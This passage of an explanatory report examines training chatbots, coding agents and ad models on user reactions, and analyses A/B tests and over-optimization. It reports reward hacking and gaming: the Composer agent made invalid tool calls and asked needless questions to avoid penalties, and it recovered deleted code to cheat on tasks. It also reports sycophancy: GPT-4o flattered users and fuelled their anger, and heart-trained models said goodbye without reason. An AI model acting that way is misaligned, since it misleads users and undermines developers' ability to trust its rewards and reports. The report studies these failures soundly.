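Kongsilp's results depend on how polite the simulated users are, because polite thanks caused the collapses. In the script for realistic shoppers, half of the shoppers gave up if the assistant bought them nothing, and a ruder population would have produced fewer misleading reactions. The third reader had an advantage, since its labelling guide included an example almost identical to one of the give-ups that its predecessor got wrong. Only τ²-bench tested that reader on customers Kongsilp did not design. Each condition had five runs, so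 a single collapse can lower the average by more than 10 points, and the 3-in-5 and 4-in-5 results are only rough guides to how often such runs fail.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) points out that simulated users tend to agree with a model's errors, and that a model in training can exploit this to win approval without doing its task. Some of what a model learns from simulated users may therefore not work with people. But El and Zou found that people preferred one trained model's sales texts to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 choices, so the gains in persuasiveness were not limited to the simulation.

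Repeated training with real people has gone better so far, as in the studies by Gao and colleagues and by Suhr and Artzi. But those users could see what the system had done, and the experiments were much shorter than a year of nightly updates.

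## Live tests in deployed products

A company can learn how people react to a newly trained model by running an A/B test. It assigns each user at random to the current model or the new one, then compares the two groups on an outcome such as the share of replies that get a thumbs up.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the model, including how often their members press buttons. If the outcome differs by more than chance would explain, the new model caused the difference. A comparison with last month's users would not show this, because a holiday or a redesigned button could also have changed how users behaved.

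An A/B test measures only the effect on the chosen outcome, and only while the test runs. This is a serious limit when the outcome is the same signal the company trained on. A reward estimator may be wrong about which replies people like, which leads to over-optimization. The test can detect these mistakes because real people replace the estimator as judges. But people may also like replies that are bad for them, and the test can't detect this because such replies raise the outcome just as good ones do.

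### Heart reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on these hearts, which users leave on about 0.1% of messages. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether new users were still active in their second week. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs up. But people who already enjoy a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, so a model that collects more hearts will not necessarily keep more users.

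The researchers trained a reward estimator on a million conversations to predict which replies would get a heart. They included enough replies with hearts to make up 10% of the examples and treated all other replies as negative. On new conversations, the estimator scored a reply with a heart above a reply without one about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

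Before using the estimator for training, Han and colleagues checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the estimator's scores for each version. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart rates that the versions had produced in live tests. But none of the ten had been trained directly to get hearts, so this result doesn't show that the estimator stays accurate once a model is optimized against it.

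They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three weighted an estimator of helpfulness at 0.7 and an estimator of safety at 0.3, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
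| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in the estimator's mean score | – | +18% | +33% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is solid, but the 9.7% gain is less certain than it looks. The researchers assigned users at random but calculated the margins of error as if every prompt came from a different person. Someone who likes leaving hearts may send dozens of prompts, so the true margins are wider than the calculated ones. If this doubled the variance, the 28% gain would still be far outside the range of chance, but the 9.7% gain would not.

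Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because Bradley–Terry scores can only be interpreted through the gaps between them. A gap of 0.25 implies that the version trained without hearts would win about 56% of comparisons against the version with the highest weight on hearts. It would win 52% against the version with the lower weight.

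Users often leave a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest weight on hearts began to write sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when users were not ending the conversation. In one conversation, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the model trained without them.

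The goodbyes probably account for little of the gain. If a reply with "bye" earns twice the usual number of hearts, the additional goodbyes explain only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. A more likely cause is that the models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer tone may be a real improvement. But the live test did not measure whether people got the help they wanted or came back the next week.

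The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the scores together. This would still allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation, but they have not tested it.

### AI characters and the failure of version 12

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. Eight came after the public launch in July 2024, and the team ran a seven-day A/B test comparing each with the model then in use.

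These tests measured how much people used the product, not whether they approved of it. "Engagement breadth" is the average share of days in the test period on which a user engaged with the characters. "Engagement depth" is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Seven of the eight versions raised both measures, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

Depth is harder to interpret than breadth. Random assignment makes the two full groups comparable, but depth includes only users who chatted, and the model can affect who chats. If a new model attracts casual users who send only a few messages, depth can fall even though nobody chats less.

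The main reward in training came from annotators who compared replies. The team also trained estimators to predict what users would do, such as press thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The predictions of these two actions agreed well with the annotators' preferences. Even so, Nie and colleagues concluded that estimators of user behaviour were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

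- Users rarely give a thumbs up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, but often give one to the final answer. The estimator therefore favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and farewells are common.
- The share of positive reactions varies between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. An estimator can predict reactions well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the reply.
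- The estimator pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

The last two biases do less harm because they affect all replies to the same prompt about equally, whereas a bias towards long answers or farewells changes which reply wins.

Version 12 was an example of over-optimization in a live product. Breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Yet on prompts from real users, the reward estimator had scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time. For successful versions, this figure was usually between 50% and 65%. On conversations from internal testing, version 12's figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the estimator's errors on user conversations.

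The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets of conversations, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within this limit, and engagement rose again. The limit is only a rule of thumb because it is based on one failure. That failure is not clear evidence against learning from user reactions, since the reward came mainly from annotators' comparisons.

After version 12, the team used the predictions of user behaviour only to help select training examples. Models write several replies to a recent prompt, and the estimators, including those that predict thumbs up and continued conversation, rank them. The best reply becomes a reference answer if its score is high enough. The damage from a bad prediction is limited because the ranking only chooses among replies that existing models write, and the annotators' preferences still count. Selection is not a complete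 safeguard, however. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four replies, but they repeated this for about 10,000 updates, and their model still learned to say goodbye too often.

Other live tests in the project compared training methods. In one, two models started from the same checkpoint, but one trained on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Earlier messages in a conversation affect what users say next, so prompts collected with an old model may not represent those a new model will receive.

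Models can also pick up bad habits from old conversations. In one offline experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from replies before the estimator scored them, so emojis could not raise the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns in the training prompts. The team now cleans the prompts as well as correcting the estimator.

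### Code completion at Cursor

Programmers judge code suggestions as part of their work. The code editor Cursor, which became Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), has a model called Tab that predicts the user's next edit. The user presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, published in September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained how they trained the model on these choices. The model then handled over 400 million requests a day.

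Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 0.25. The model should therefore show a suggestion when p is 40%, which gives an expected reward of 0.15, and show nothing when p is 10%, because the expected reward would be −0.15. To set any other threshold t, a developer can reward acceptance with 1 − t and rejection with −t. The real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and whether it moves the user to another part of the code.

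According to Jackson and colleagues, GitHub's rival tool Copilot used a separate filter in 2022, with 11 simple features and a threshold of 15%. Training the Tab model itself lets it use what it has learned about code to decide whether to make a suggestion.

Cursor used the policy gradient. The team kept the feedback on-policy by releasing each updated model to users and collecting their choices before the next update. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

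Together, these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300 (an invented number). The new model would make 790, of which users would accept about 303, and rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. The main benefit was therefore fewer interruptions, which is what the reward was designed to achieve. But Jackson and colleagues don't describe a randomised comparison, so changes in who used the editor, or what they were working on, could explain part of the difference.

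Acceptance is also an incomplete measure of usefulness, because users can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could also favour many short and simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters users keep, and reports a 20% increase for its newer model.

### A coding agent with a new version every five hours

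Cursor's Composer is a coding agent, a model that carries out a request by reading files, running commands and editing code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how they trained it on users' reactions. One cycle works as follows:

1. Users work with the current version, producing billions of tokens of interactions.
2. The system turns their responses into rewards, usually within an hour of the agent suggesting an edit.
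3. The team updates the model's parameters.
4. The new version takes a set of automatic tests, including the company's own coding benchmark.
5. If it has not become significantly worse, the team releases it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback concerns the version the team is about to update. Jackson and colleagues warn that older feedback would make over-optimization more likely. They also need large batches of data because the reactions are noisy.

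In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays is a better signal than immediate acceptance, since the user has had time to run the code. But the new version also responded 10.3% faster, which could itself have made users less impatient. The researchers don't report the size of the test or any margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable these small gains are.

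Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. One used tool calls, the formatted requests an agent writes to read a file or run a command. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as failures.

The other problem was that the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the code it wrote, so asking a question avoided any penalty. Such questions are useful when a request is unclear, but asking never scored worse than editing, and the agent made fewer and fewer edits. The team noticed the decline while monitoring the agent and changed the reward until the rate of edits was stable.

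Cursor's simplified reward for code completion helps to explain both problems, because it gives a model a higher expected reward for doing nothing than for attempting something unlikely to succeed. This incentive is right for optional suggestions, since the user loses little when none appears. But an agent has been asked to do the work, so a developer who gives failure a negative reward also has to make sure that the agent can't get a higher reward by avoiding the task.

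Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to hide in a live product, because users who are trying to get something done notice when the agent fails. This argument applies well to broken tool calls but less well to unnecessary questions, which can look reasonable in any single conversation. The team found that problem by looking at the editing rate across many conversations.

Later releases have not settled how much live feedback contributes. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports no new results from user feedback and attributes the model's improvement to other methods. One was self-distillation, with a short hint inserted where the agent had made a mistake. Another was training on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor, with tests to check the results. The model sometimes cheated on these tasks too, once by recovering deleted code from a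 leftover file. In December 2026, Cursor's product page, *Composer*, still described the live-feedback method but gave no newer figures for it.

### Advertising text trained on clicks

The eBay study found signs that shoppers' behaviour could improve translated product titles, but it had no live test. Meta tested its advertising model live between February and April 2024, and Jiang and colleagues published the results in July 2025. The test included 34,849 advertisers in the United States, who used a tool that suggests new versions of their advertisements. Half of them, chosen at random, got suggestions from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate curated examples, and the other half got them from the same model after further training on click rates.

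The further training raised click rates by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% of views. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Unlike the analysis of heart reactions, this analysis treated each advertiser as a single unit, matching the random assignment.

The reward estimator behind this gain was weak. Although it was trained on about 7 million pairs of texts, it picked the text with the higher click rate in only 57% of new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Many of its apparent mistakes are probably due to chance. A text with 2,000 views, the minimum for inclusion, and a click rate of 3% gets about 60 clicks, give or take 8, so the better of two similar texts often gets the lower measured click rate. A model can learn from such an estimator if the estimator's small advantage over guessing holds across many advertisements.

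Over-optimization appeared here too. As training continued, the estimator's score kept rising, but the texts eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers chose an earlier version of the model using a small number of human judgments and a second estimator trained on different data.

Advertisers also had to select a text before anyone saw it. Those with the new model created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8), though not more advertisements. This suggests that they preferred its texts. The extra versions also complicate the main result. Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often, so having more versions could raise click rates even if the average text were no better.

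Clicks are a closer measure of benefit to advertisers than hearts are of benefit to chatbot users, but advertisers ultimately want sales. Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks because purchases were too rare to provide a clear signal. Exaggerated ad text could attract more clicks without leading to more purchases, and the test did not measure purchases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

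OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it reported that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. According to OpenAI, this and other changes weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably made the flattery worse.

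Thumbs data was therefore a likely contributor, but not the only possible one. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results for a version trained without the thumbs data, which would have shown how much of the flattery came from that data.

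Before release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. The A/B test also looked good, because the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. In such tests OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had trained the model partly to win approval, which is also what these signals measure, and all three can improve if people enjoy flattery.

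Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because results with users were good, and later called this the wrong decision. The company said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and let concerns about a model's personality block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its general release.

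Later evidence from Meta supports the suspicion about thumbs. Nie and colleagues linked the GPT-4o episode to their finding about thumbs up at the end of conversations. An estimator trained on such data can learn to associate flattery with approval even if users were thanking the chatbot for an earlier answer. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people reward flattery itself, cleaner data will not help, and developers need a separate measure of honesty. If flattery merely occurs when people tend to press the button, comparing replies from the same point in a conversation would remove much of the bias.

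### Who judged, and what they could see

The table compares the six systems by where the feedback came from, what the judges knew, how quickly developers used the verdicts, and what else could have stopped a bad model.

| System | Who judged | What the judges could see | Speed of use | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI (hearts) | The few users who add hearts | The reply, but often not whether it was true | One round, from a log | Estimators of helpfulness and safety |
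| Meta's AI characters | Mainly annotators, with some user signals | The conversation and the character's description | A new version about once a month | Human comparisons, separate test conversations, A/B tests of use |
| Cursor's code completion | Programmers | The suggestion within their own code | 1.5 to 2 hours | None reported |
| Cursor's coding agent | Programmers | The edits, and often whether the code worked | About 5 hours | Automatic tests and monitoring |
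| Meta's advertising text | Facebook users, after advertisers had chosen the text | The advertisement, before any purchase | One round, from a log | A second estimator and a few human judgments |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT users who press thumbs | The reply, but often not its consequences | Not reported | Offline tests, expert testers, an A/B test |

Programmers were in the best position to judge, because they knew what they wanted and could often run the result. The coding agent still learned to avoid difficult tasks, because its reward left out some of the cases where it had done nothing useful. The programmers could see those failures, but their judgment of them didn't affect the reward.

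Fast updates keep the feedback relevant to the current model, but they leave people little time to examine each version. Cursor's five-hour cycle relies on automatic tests, which can only catch problems that someone has thought to test for. More time for review does not help if nobody acts on the warnings, as happened with GPT-4o.

The studies also measure weak feedback against different baselines. The advertising trial comes closest to a comparison with full supervision, because its control group used a model trained on reference texts alone. Adding click data improved on that model, but the trial did not test whether more reference texts would have helped as much. In the heart experiment, the control model had already been trained on annotators' preferences, so the result shows what hearts added to those. All of these figures come from companies' reports on their own products, and companies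 have little reason to publish a test in which user feedback made no difference.
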